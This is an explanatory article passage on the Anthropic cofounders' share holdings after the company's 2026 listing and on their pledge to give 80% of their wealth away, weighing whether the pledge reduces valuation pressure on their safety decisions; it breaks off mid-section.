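# Anthropic cofounders' stakes and their pledges to give away most of their wealth

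## The cofounders' shares and how their value rose

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. The company counts seven of them as its cofounders, and all seven still hold senior posts there. In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Each cofounder then held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion, and had promised to give 80% of that wealth to philanthropy.

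The cofounders also make or influence Anthropic's safety decisions: whether to train, release, restrict or pause a model, and how to assess and report its risks. These decisions can move the share price, because a company that holds back a model gives up the revenue from it, at least for a while, and investors may conclude that it will hold back the next one too. The cofounders therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning that they must judge on other people's behalf while standing to gain from one of the answers. The pull of valuation is how much a decision's effect on the share price sways the person making it.

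People disagree about how the pledge affects the cofounders' financial incentive to raise Anthropic's value. Some argue that someone who has promised to give away four fifths of a fortune has much less reason to enlarge it. Others answer that the remaining fifth is still worth billions, and that a donor with causes to fund also wants a high share price. Still others think money never influenced the seven cofounders as much as their wish to keep control of the company and keep up with its rivals.

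### What each cofounder owns

Private companies do not have to publish who owns them, so outsiders could only guess at the cofounders' stakes until Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law therefore requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight they must give each.

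The S-1's ownership table lists holdings as of September 30, 2026. The share counts below are from that table, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The last column multiplies them by $83, the price at which Anthropic later sold its shares.

| Cofounder | Role | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244,173,040 | $20.3 billion |
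| Chris Olah | Interpretability research lead | 242,882,420 | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242,351,170 | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242,271,840 | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241,408,940 | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240,637,980 | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231,809,780 | $19.2 billion |

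Each count includes the shares that a cofounder holds directly or through trusts, plus 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units due within 60 days of the table's date. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so it is worth only the difference between that price and the market price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the holder receives after staying at the company for a set time. The table omits the options' fixed prices, so the last column is slightly too high. Even if the options were worth nothing, each stake would shrink by only $181 million, or less than 1%.

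The October filing did not give Anthropic's total number of shares, so Lichtenberg calculated it from another figure to find what fraction of the company the cofounders held. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund that the company owns and that is separate from the cofounders' pledge, and said those shares were 5% of the fully diluted total on June 30. The fully diluted total includes every share that would exist if all holders of options, stock units and convertible notes turned them into shares. The 5% figure implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, so a stake of 240 million was about 1.4% of the company. Together the seven cofounders held roughly a tenth of Anthropic.

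Benjamin Mann is missing from the ownership table in Anthropic's S-1. He has been at Anthropic since its founding, and the company acknowledges in the filing that people often call him a co-founder, but it excludes him from its own use of the term. He is also not a member of the Founder LLC, through which the other seven jointly hold a majority of general shareholder votes. US rules require the table to cover directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% and anyone selling shares in the offering. Mann apparently falls into none of those groups, so the size of his stake, which could be as large as the others', is not public.

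The S-1 lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, which would be the largest total of the seven cofounders. This includes 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donor gives assets away irrevocably but still recommends which charities receive them and when. Amodei no longer owns those shares, though he votes them under proxy agreements. Lichtenberg left them out, which moves Amodei from first place to sixth. Lichtenberg's count is better for measuring personal gain, because a rise in the price of those shares (worth about $380 million at $83 each) cannot make Amodei richer.

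### From $4 billion to $1.5 trillion

A private company's valuation is the share price that investors agree to in a funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares. Anthropic's first round closed in May 2021 and raised $124.6 million, according to the *Anthropic Report* (2024) from Notice, which sells data on private companies. Notice put the company's valuation at $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and $18.1 billion in early 2024.

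The large jumps in Anthropic's valuation came later. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports a valuation of $61.5 billion for the March 2025 funding round, and a round that September raised it to $183 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion three months later, Institutional Investor reported. The table below shows the value of one cofounder's stake alongside these valuations. The rows up to May 2026 take 1.4% of the valuation, and the last two rows multiply share counts by share prices.

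| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | One cofounder's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $4 billion | $56 million |
| Early 2024 | $18.1 billion | $250 million |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $860 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $2.6 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $5.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $13.5 billion |
| November 18, 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $20 billion |
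| Early December 2026 | about $2.2 trillion | $28 billion |

The early rows are probably too low. Each funding round creates new shares, and existing owners' fractions of the company shrink unless they receive some of them, so a cofounder with 1.4% in 2026 very likely had more than that in 2023. The May 2026 row somewhat overstates the value of the cofounders' common shares because it uses the price of preferred stock, which carries rights that common shares lack. Investors in that round, the Series H, paid $589 a share, equal to $58.90 after Anthropic split each common share into ten in September.

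Growth in sales accounts for much of the rise. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. But *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) calculates that, at the late November price, Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its revenue of the past year. An investor who pays that much is paying mostly for future revenue from models that Anthropic has yet to train or release. This makes the share price sensitive to news that a safety decision can produce. If Anthropic postponed a model by a few months, the lost sales might be modest, but the effect on the share price would be large if investors changed what they expect of the following five years.

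No press estimate of the cofounders' wealth from before October 2026 rested on a published share count, so these estimates need some care. The best known is *Forbes*'s figure of $3.7 billion each, which Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* in January 2026, the day after Dario Amodei wrote publicly about the pledge. The figure did not account for funding talks then under way at a valuation of $350 billion. At the earlier valuation of $183 billion, it implies that each cofounder owned 2% of the company. *Bloomberg* instead underestimated the stakes. After the May round, it calculated that each of the Amodeis owned less than 1%, as Pedchenko reported, which would have made a stake worth under $9.7 billion. The share counts in the S-1 give about $14 billion at that round's price.

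When the cofounders pledged in January 2026 to give away most of their wealth, their fortunes were much smaller than they are now. At the share price of early December, keeping 20% of a stake would still leave each of them with about $5.7 billion. That is more than *Forbes* estimated the entire stake was worth when the pledge made the news, and more than 1.4% of the $350 billion valuation then under discussion. They could not have known in January how far the price would rise.

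### The listing and the weeks after it

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78. *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing of November 10, gives a fully diluted valuation of $1.404 trillion at the top of that range, which implies 18 billion shares. Investors then ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a larger sale of 980 million shares. The company was selling 956 million of them, and the seven cofounders were selling the other 23,648,646.

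Each cofounder sold exactly 3,378,378 shares. At $74 a share, the middle of the original price range, that comes to $250 million, so the cofounders seem to have chosen the dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. At the final price of $83, each received about $280 million before tax and the banks' fees. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) discusses these sales alongside the later fall in the share price. Little can be inferred from the timing, because Anthropic had disclosed the number of shares on November 10 and fixed the price before public trading began. The banks bought the shares from the cofounders at that fixed price, which gave the cofounders certainty about the value of a small part of their holdings.

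The sale was about 1.4% of each holding. Novaknown lists about 237 million remaining shares for each cofounder, while 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), citing the final prospectus, lists 239 to 242 million. Subtracting the sale from the September counts gives between 237 and 241 million for six of the seven and about 228 million for McCandlish. The counts may differ because they treat options, stock units and shares in donor-advised funds differently, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion about incentives. The new shares that Anthropic issued matter slightly more. They cut a cofounder's fraction of the company from 1.4% to about 1.3%, so a stake was worth $20 billion at the listing rather than $21 billion, which is 1.4% of $1.5 trillion.

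Trading began on November 19 with a first sale at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and at $88.91 on the second, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. On November 24 they closed at $81.91, below the listing price, and that week they touched $73.85. They then rose sharply, gaining about 16% on November 30 alone, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). In early December the price reached a record of $123.18, with a close of $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

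Each cofounder still holds 237 million shares, so every $1 increase in the share price adds $237 million to the value of that stake. Between the low in late November and the close about a week later, in early December, each stake rose from about $17.5 billion to $28.4 billion. That gain of nearly $11 billion was almost forty times the cash each cofounder had received from the listing. These are paper gains, and the cofounders cannot sell for now because of a lockup, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell their shares.

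Most of that movement probably had little to do with the cofounders' decisions. Tangermann linked the November fall to high inflation figures, new US tariffs and a sell-off across technology companies. The December record came as investors weighed a statement by US agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. Because of this noise, a cofounder who delays a model may never be able to tell how the delay affected the share price, which could weaken the temptation to avoid delays. But an executive can fear an effect without measuring it precisely, and one who has just watched $11 billion appear in a week has seen how much market sentiment can matter.

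### Shares granted after the pledge

Anthropic's S-1 states that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation." Pay consultants consider this unusual because founders' pay normally diverges as their jobs do. According to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. These salaries are tiny compared with the stakes, since a one-cent change in the share price changes the value of 237 million shares by $2.37 million, more than a year's salary at the new rate.

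The pledge was public by late January 2026, before Anthropic made the equity awards. In February it gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units, and in July another 537,000 units. It discloses these awards only for the Amodeis because they are the only cofounders it classes as executive officers. Gerut infers that the other five received the same awards. The inference is strong, because all seven have identical numbers of options and of units due by late November, and those numbers fit the Amodeis' grants to within a few shares.

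The roughly 2.9 million stock units in these awards were worth about $244 million per person at the listing price. Gerut estimated that the whole package, including options, would be worth about $505 million if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. The ownership table above omits most of these units because it counts only those due within 60 days.

The new awards added less than 2% to the number of shares each cofounder held, so they barely increased the cofounders' exposure to the share price. The cofounders own their older shares outright and would keep them if they resigned, but the new units vest quarterly over several years, and only while the holder remains at Anthropic. A cofounder who left in protest over a safety decision would forfeit any unvested units. That loss would be slight compared with a stake of $20 billion or more, and it seems unlikely to decide whether someone left.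 The awards are still evidence of how Anthropic approaches pay, since it gave more equity to at least two of the cofounders, and probably all seven, after all seven had announced that they would give most of theirs away.

### Who makes the safety decisions

The seven cofounders hold nearly equal stakes but have unequal roles in safety decisions. Anthropic's main rules for these decisions are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as their capabilities grow. Under the version adopted in October 2024, staff tested a model, reported on what it could do and how well the safeguards worked, and sent the reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a final decision. The officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy, also ruled on how to interpret unclear wording.

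Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. McCandlish was its Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when the company announced that Kaplan was taking over. Anthropic has since revised its responsible scaling policy and may have given the post to someone else. Under the 2024 arrangement, Amodei and Kaplan, both cofounders, had the final say on whether a model was safe enough. According to the S-1, each owned more than 240 million shares, and each has made the pledge.

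The other cofounders' influence is less direct. Olah leads interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model and can provide evidence about whether it is safe. Brown is in charge of the computing power needed for training. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, which had to approve any change to the policy under the 2024 version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

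## What the pledge promises and how often such promises are kept

Keeping the pledge would remove most of the cofounders' financial interest in Anthropic. But they have set no date for their gifts and can withdraw the promise. A lockup also restricts nearly all their shares until at least May 2027.

### How the pledge became public

The cofounders made the promise well before most people heard of it. The first public mention seems to be a passing remark, which few people noticed, in a long video from December 2024. Judging by the valuations before and after that date, 80% of one cofounder's stake was then worth between $200 million and $700 million. At the listing price it was worth about $16 billion. Someone who willingly promised the smaller sum may find the larger one harder to give away. But the 20% that each of them would keep has also grown, from perhaps $100 million to $4 billion,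 so keeping the promise would now reduce their comfort less.

The pledge became widely known on January 26, 2026, when Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* lists bioterrorism, autocracy and growing inequality among those dangers. Amodei mentions the pledge while arguing that wealthy people have an obligation to help address inequality. He complains that many of them, especially in the technology industry, now see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. He counters that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US program against AIDS abroad, have saved tens of millions of lives.

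Amodei says he worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society," a phrase Fore quoted the next day. He noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, even though most of AI's economic effects had yet to arrive. He presents the pledge as a response to inequality, not as a way to keep money out of safety decisions, which may explain why it has no deadline. A gift made in 2045 would still spread wealth, but it could influence a 2027 decision about releasing a model only if the person deciding already thought of the money as gone.

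The pledge covers only wealth, but Amodei also writes, in a passage quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power." Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a cofounder stays in the Founder LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. A cofounder could therefore give away 98% of a stake and still help decide how the LLC votes.

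### Wealth or equity

In his essay, Amodei describes the pledge as 80% of "our wealth." In the S-1, Anthropic describes it as 80% of the cofounders' "personal equity in Anthropic." Wealth also includes cash, houses, other investments and anything a cofounder might later earn elsewhere. The two amounts are probably nearly the same today, because Anthropic shares must make up almost everything the cofounders own, but the amounts will diverge as the cofounders sell shares.

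Each cofounder received $280 million in the November sale. Under the essay's wording, they owe charity four fifths of what remains after tax. Under the S-1's wording, what they owe from the sale depends on when the equity is measured. The sold shares count if the 80% applies to the shares a cofounder held when making the promise, but not if it applies to the shares held when making the gift. In the second case, a cofounder could shrink the obligation by selling first. Nothing suggests that any of the seven plans to do this.

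It is also unclear whether "personal" equity covers shares cofounders hold through trusts. According to Lichtenberg, Daniela Amodei's total also includes about 264,500 of her spouse's options and restricted stock units. These are worth at most $22 million at the listing price, so they hardly matter, but large family trusts could matter.

Neither wording makes clear whether later grants count, though both most naturally read as including them, since new shares add to a person's wealth and equity. For the stock units Anthropic granted in 2026, the question affects about $195 million per cofounder, roughly 1% of the sum promised. It would matter more if the company kept making such awards for decades.

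The usual dollar figure for the pledge is the Associated Press's estimate of $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This matches 80% of the 1.69 billion shares in the September ownership table. Leaving out the shares that the cofounders sold in the listing lowers it to $110 billion. Changes in the share price have a much larger effect. Also without those shares, the pledge was worth $98 billion at the late November low and $159 billion at the early December close of $119.68.

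### What the cofounders are free to change

Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1. They are not legally binding, and the timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided, even though the pledged share is 80%. A cofounder who gave 30% and stopped would therefore break a public promise but not a contract.

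American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, typically when the charity has relied on it, for instance by starting a building. The cofounders have named no recipient, so it is hard to see who could sue. The S-1's language is still weak evidence of what the seven intend. A company can be liable for misleading statements in a registration statement, so its lawyers have good reason to describe any personal promise as cautiously as possible.

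The cofounders are also free to choose where the money goes first. Sataua lists charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds and other philanthropic vehicles as options. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and a donor-advised fund has no annual minimum. In both cases the donor no longer owns the shares, even if decades pass before a working charity receives anything. But the owners of a limited liability company, which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose for their philanthropy in 2015, can take the money back. A cofounder who put shares into such a company would therefore keep a personal financial interest in them, even after calling them dedicated to philanthropy.

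The only large irrevocable gift on record is Dario Amodei's transfer of 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds. It amounts to about 2.3% of what he would have to give to reach 80%, counting those shares as part of his original stake. Other cofounders may have given shares away outright before September, but the ownership table would not show those gifts. Pollard reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one cofounder will also donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings program for children.

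Owners of Anthropic shares could give them away before the public listing. Pollard writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally. The seven cofounders may have had reasons to wait, including tax.

### When large gifts become possible

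Anthropic's cofounders face a longer lockup than its other insiders. According to Canelakes, it lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of November 18, 2026, but may end earlier, after the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results. Part of the cofounders' holdings becomes eligible for release around day 180. The table compares these dates with the releases for other holders, which come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

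| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by directors, officers and staff other than the cofounders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| About May 17, 2027 | Part of the cofounders' shares |
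| November 18, 2027, at the latest | The rest of the cofounders' shares |

A lockup can delay gifts as well as sales. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. Lockup agreements often let an insider transfer shares to a charity that accepts the same restrictions, so a cofounder might be able to give earlier, but the charity would have to wait to sell. Charities are therefore unlikely to receive large gifts they can spend before mid-May 2027, and most such gifts will have to wait until the following autumn. Until then, each cofounder's stake will probably stay about the same size.

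Even after the lockup ends, the pledge will take longer to fulfill because of its size. Four fifths of the cofounders' remaining shares is about 1.33 billion, more than the 1.127 billion that investors bought in the listing, including the extra shares the banks took under their option. If the cofounders or the charities sold that many shares quickly, they would probably push the price down and reduce the value of the gift.

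Spending the proceeds well takes time too. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Tuna and Moskovitz founded, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard. At the listing price, one cofounder's pledge is worth twice that. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

### How US tax law treats gifts of shares

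A donor can give more by donating shares that have risen in value than by selling them and donating the cash. The cofounders acquired most of their holdings when Anthropic was worth very little, so nearly all of the sale price would be a capital gain. A Californian in the top bracket pays 23.8% of such a gain to the federal government and up to 13.3% to the state, so selling $100 million of shares leaves about $63 million. If the owner donates the shares instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the charity can sell them for the full $100 million.

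The pledge therefore costs a cofounder less than its headline value. A cofounder who gives away $16 billion of shares gives up about $10 billion that he or she could have spent after tax. That is still most of the fortune, because the same tax would apply to any shares kept and later sold.

Donors can also deduct from their taxable income the market value of donated shares they had held for more than a year. For shares that have risen in value, the yearly limit is 30% of income for gifts to public charities and donor-advised funds, and 20% for gifts to most private foundations. Donors can carry any excess forward for five years. These limits make the deduction too small to be a good financial reason for giving away 80%. A cofounder who gave away $16 billion, sold the remaining 20% for $4 billion and had little other income could deduct at most about $1.2 billion.

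Tax law affects when cofounders give. Before the listing, a donor who gave Anthropic shares to a typical private foundation could deduct only the shares' original cost, which for founders was almost nothing. Once shares trade freely on a public market, the donor can usually deduct their full value, so a cofounder who wanted a foundation had reason to wait. US law also forgives the tax on gains made during a person's lifetime when shares pass at death, and it exempts bequests to charity from estate tax. A cofounder can therefore hold the shares for life and leave them to charity with no tax on the gain, so the tax system puts little pressure on anyone to give soon.

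### The record of the Giving Pledge

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signatories, most of them billionaires, promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. Like the cofounders' pledge, it is a public moral commitment that is not legally binding. Musk, Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison have signed it. Fore mentions reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the pledge, arguing that Gates would pass the money to left-wing nonprofits. Signatories can therefore doubt the promise for reasons other than greed.

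In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank critical of concentrated wealth, first examined the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010. Thirty-two were still billionaires in 2025, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Among the 2010 signatories still living, the review found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had already given away half their wealth.

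Living signatories have given slowly, but that doesn't mean they have broken the pledge, because they can still give by will. Signatories' combined fortune nearly quadrupled, but the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose more than fivefold over roughly the same years. Some signatories gave a great deal and still grew richer because the shares they kept gained value faster than they gave it away.

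Signatories who have died allow a firmer test. The institute counted 22 such Americans, with a combined $43.4 billion at death. For each, it divided lifetime giving and bequests by the sum of that giving and the person's final net worth, and it counted the promise as kept if the result was at least 50%. It reported that eight of the 22, or 36%, kept the promise and 13 fell short, which leaves one person unaccounted for. That person may be Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops and gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Adding him to the eight would make nine of 22, or 41%.

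This count may understate giving. Some of the estates were still being settled, a surviving spouse who inherits may give the money later, and public records miss some private gifts. The count may also overstate giving because it treats money as given once it reaches a donor's own foundation, even if the foundation has not spent it.

The formula also understates giving by people who donate early and whose remaining wealth then grows. Suppose an Anthropic cofounder gave away 80% of a $20 billion stake in 2027 and the remaining $4 billion grew fivefold by the time they died. The formula would divide $16 billion by $36 billion, and the result, 44%, would count as giving less than half. The true rate of kept promises is therefore probably somewhat higher than 36%, though 22 cases are too few to say how much.

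### How far that record applies to the cofounders

The seven cofounders are in their thirties and forties, much younger than most of the Giving Pledge signatories who have died were. They could take another forty years to give, which is enough time to finish or to change their minds. Their promise to give away 80% is also more demanding than the Giving Pledge, which a signatory could meet by giving away 55%.

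The cofounders' histories give some reason to expect a better record than the average billionaire's, because some of them thought about giving long before they were wealthy and know organizations that could help them do it. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both signed Giving What We Can's separate pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride to a fellowship event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

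The cofounders' beliefs about AI may also lead them to give sooner. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," but he expects AI donors to act with more urgency because they see extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Someone who thinks the next decade will be decisive has little reason to save the money for a bequest. The same belief could keep the cofounders too busy running Anthropic to plan gifts on this scale, and procrastination is a common reason billionaires' pledges fail.

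The seven cofounders' chances of keeping the pledge are also probably not independent. They made the same promise together and work together, so if one gives early, the others will probably feel pressure to follow, and if several delay, delay will come to seem normal. The Giving Pledge record is a reason not to assume that all seven will reach 80%, but the cofounders differ from the people it covers in too many ways to assume that only a third will.

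Better evidence should start to become available after May 2027. US rules require directors and executive officers of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days, so outsiders can follow at least Dario and Daniela Amodei's giving. A large transfer soon after the lockup ends would greatly strengthen the case that they mean to keep the promise. If neither has given much by the end of 2028, the lockup could no longer explain the delay.

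## The case that the pledge weakens the pull of valuation

If the cofounders intend to keep their pledges, there are four reasons to expect the share price to influence their safety decisions less than their $20 billion stakes would suggest. They would lose less private wealth if the price fell. They would lose the trust of staff and outsiders if they broke a public promise. People willing to give away 80% of a fortune probably never cared mainly about money. And donors who fear an AI catastrophe would not risk one to make larger gifts. Most people who have made parts of this case were talking about their own shares or their colleagues', so applying it to the cofounders takes some reconstruction.

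### Less private wealth to lose

At the listing price, each cofounder's remaining 237 million shares were worth $19.7 billion. If the price halved, a cofounder who planned to keep everything would lose nearly $10 billion. One who planned to keep a fifth would lose about $2 billion and still have about $2 billion to spend. Since an extra dollar matters less to someone that rich, the smaller loss might make little difference to them.

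Even if Anthropic's valuation collapsed completely, the cofounders would still be comfortable. Each received about $280 million from the November sale, or roughly $176 million after tax at the top Californian rates. A cofounder who gave away four fifths of that would keep about $35 million. Anthropic also pays some of the costs of being a prominent billionaire, including $2.75 million to guard Dario Amodei in 2025, four times his salary (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*).

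This argument about the cofounders is a reconstruction, but other people have acted on the idea behind it, that a financial stake can affect judgment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, wrote that month that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit over safety in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic also wants the trustees who elect most of its board to be "financially disinterested," presumably because money could affect their judgment.

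But a cofounder who keeps the pledge still has a fifth of an enormous stake to protect, whereas Coxon and the trustees have no shares. A cofounder who privately expects to give away only half has two and a half times as much to gain or lose as one who expects to keep a fifth.

### The cost of breaking a public promise

The cofounders made their promise in public and repeated it in the documents for the listing, including a founders' letter that Lake (2026) describes in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*. If they quietly kept the money, journalists and employees would notice. The employees might care most, because many have made pledges of their own. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, Canelakes reports, and *TechCrunch* estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. A cofounder who backed out would have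 to face colleagues who had kept their pledges and whom rival companies are always trying to hire.

That makes the pledge more believable, and so more likely that the cofounders regard most of their shares as belonging to charity. The pledge may also attract employees who care about Anthropic's mission and would object if the company rushed out a dangerous model. This argument, too, is mostly a reconstruction, though one Anthropic employee came close to making it in the discussion under Carlsmith's post. They had considered irrevocably committing all their equity to charity, mainly so that the company would have someone visibly free of financial bias in a crisis, but doubted that doing so would have changed their own judgment much.

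But the cofounders promised only to give money away, and keeping that promise doesn't require careful decisions. A cofounder could release a model too early, watch the share price rise, donate 80% of the larger fortune and still meet the pledge's terms. The pledge also demanded little of the cofounders when they made it, because they can revoke it and nearly all of the giving lies in the future, whereas Coxon made his sacrifice on the day he left.

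The pledge has not won over some of the outsiders who worry most about AI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) recounts how prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic in the run-up to its listing, months after the pledge became public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." These critics object mainly to the technology Anthropic is building, so their distrust reveals little about whether they think the cofounders are greedy, but it does suggest that a promise about money cannot resolve their concerns.

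### What the pledge suggests about motive

The pledge may instead be evidence that money never motivated the cofounders much, in which case the pledge does little to change their incentives.

Benjamin Mann, who is not one of the seven who pledged, makes this kind of argument about Anthropic's staff. In 2025 Meta was offering some AI researchers around $100 million to switch employers. Mann said Anthropic had lost fewer people than many rivals because its staff reasoned that the best outcome at Meta was to make money. Wccftech quotes him describing the alternative as "my best case at Anthropic is we affect the future of humanity." The cofounders' own history also supports this argument. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology. Some also mentioned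 personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The pledge adds less to this evidence if many money-driven founders would make it too. Suppose an observer initially thinks a cofounder is equally likely to be driven by money or by the mission. If 90% of mission-driven founders would make such a pledge but only 30% of money-driven ones would, seeing it should raise the observer's confidence that the cofounder is mission-driven from 50% to 75%. If 60% of money-driven founders would make it, that confidence should rise only to 60%.

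Nobody knows the real percentages, but there are reasons to think the second case is closer to the truth. A revocable promise is easy to make, and refusing would have been awkward for anyone whose six colleagues were all in favor. Because the cofounders may have influenced one another, seven identical pledges are much weaker evidence than seven people's independent decisions to give away 80% of their wealth. Large, irrevocable gifts would be stronger evidence.

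### Larger gifts against the risk of catastrophe

A donor still wants a high share price because it determines how much there is to give. But a donor who takes AI risk seriously should sacrifice a great deal of money to avoid even a small chance of disaster. Amodei supplies the premise in his January 2026 essay, where he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to wield it. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, and rough arithmetic shows how strong it is.

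Suppose releasing a model now, instead of after more testing, would raise the share price by 1%. At the listing price, one cofounder's planned gift would grow by about $160 million. The most effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so the extra money could save about 32,000 people. If the early release added a one in 250,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people in the world, it would cause about as many deaths on average as the extra money could prevent.

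The conclusion holds even if the donor counts everyone else's gifts. Lake reports that Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good through the cofounders' pledge, its Public Benefit Fund and its employee donation scheme. Those shares were worth about $300 billion at the listing price, and a 1% rise would add $3 billion, enough to save 600,000 people at the same cost per life. The early release would then do more harm than good if it added a risk of more than about one in 14,000. Counting future generations would make the acceptable risk much smaller.

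In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, one participant said that if someone cares more about money than about human survival, something went wrong long before they received shares. Another replied that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious when survival is at stake, and that even honorable people tend to rationalize when the evidence is ambiguous.

The main weakness of the arithmetic is that safety tests cannot distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million, and the two lead to opposite decisions here. A cofounder who would never knowingly accept a catastrophe in order to give more away might still, without noticing, settle on the estimate that lets the release go ahead.

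### An employee's defense and the reply to it

The Anthropic employee who had thought about committing all their equity was responding to a participant who had asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The participant suggested that a basic precaution would be to make sure this conclusion could not cost him a fortune.

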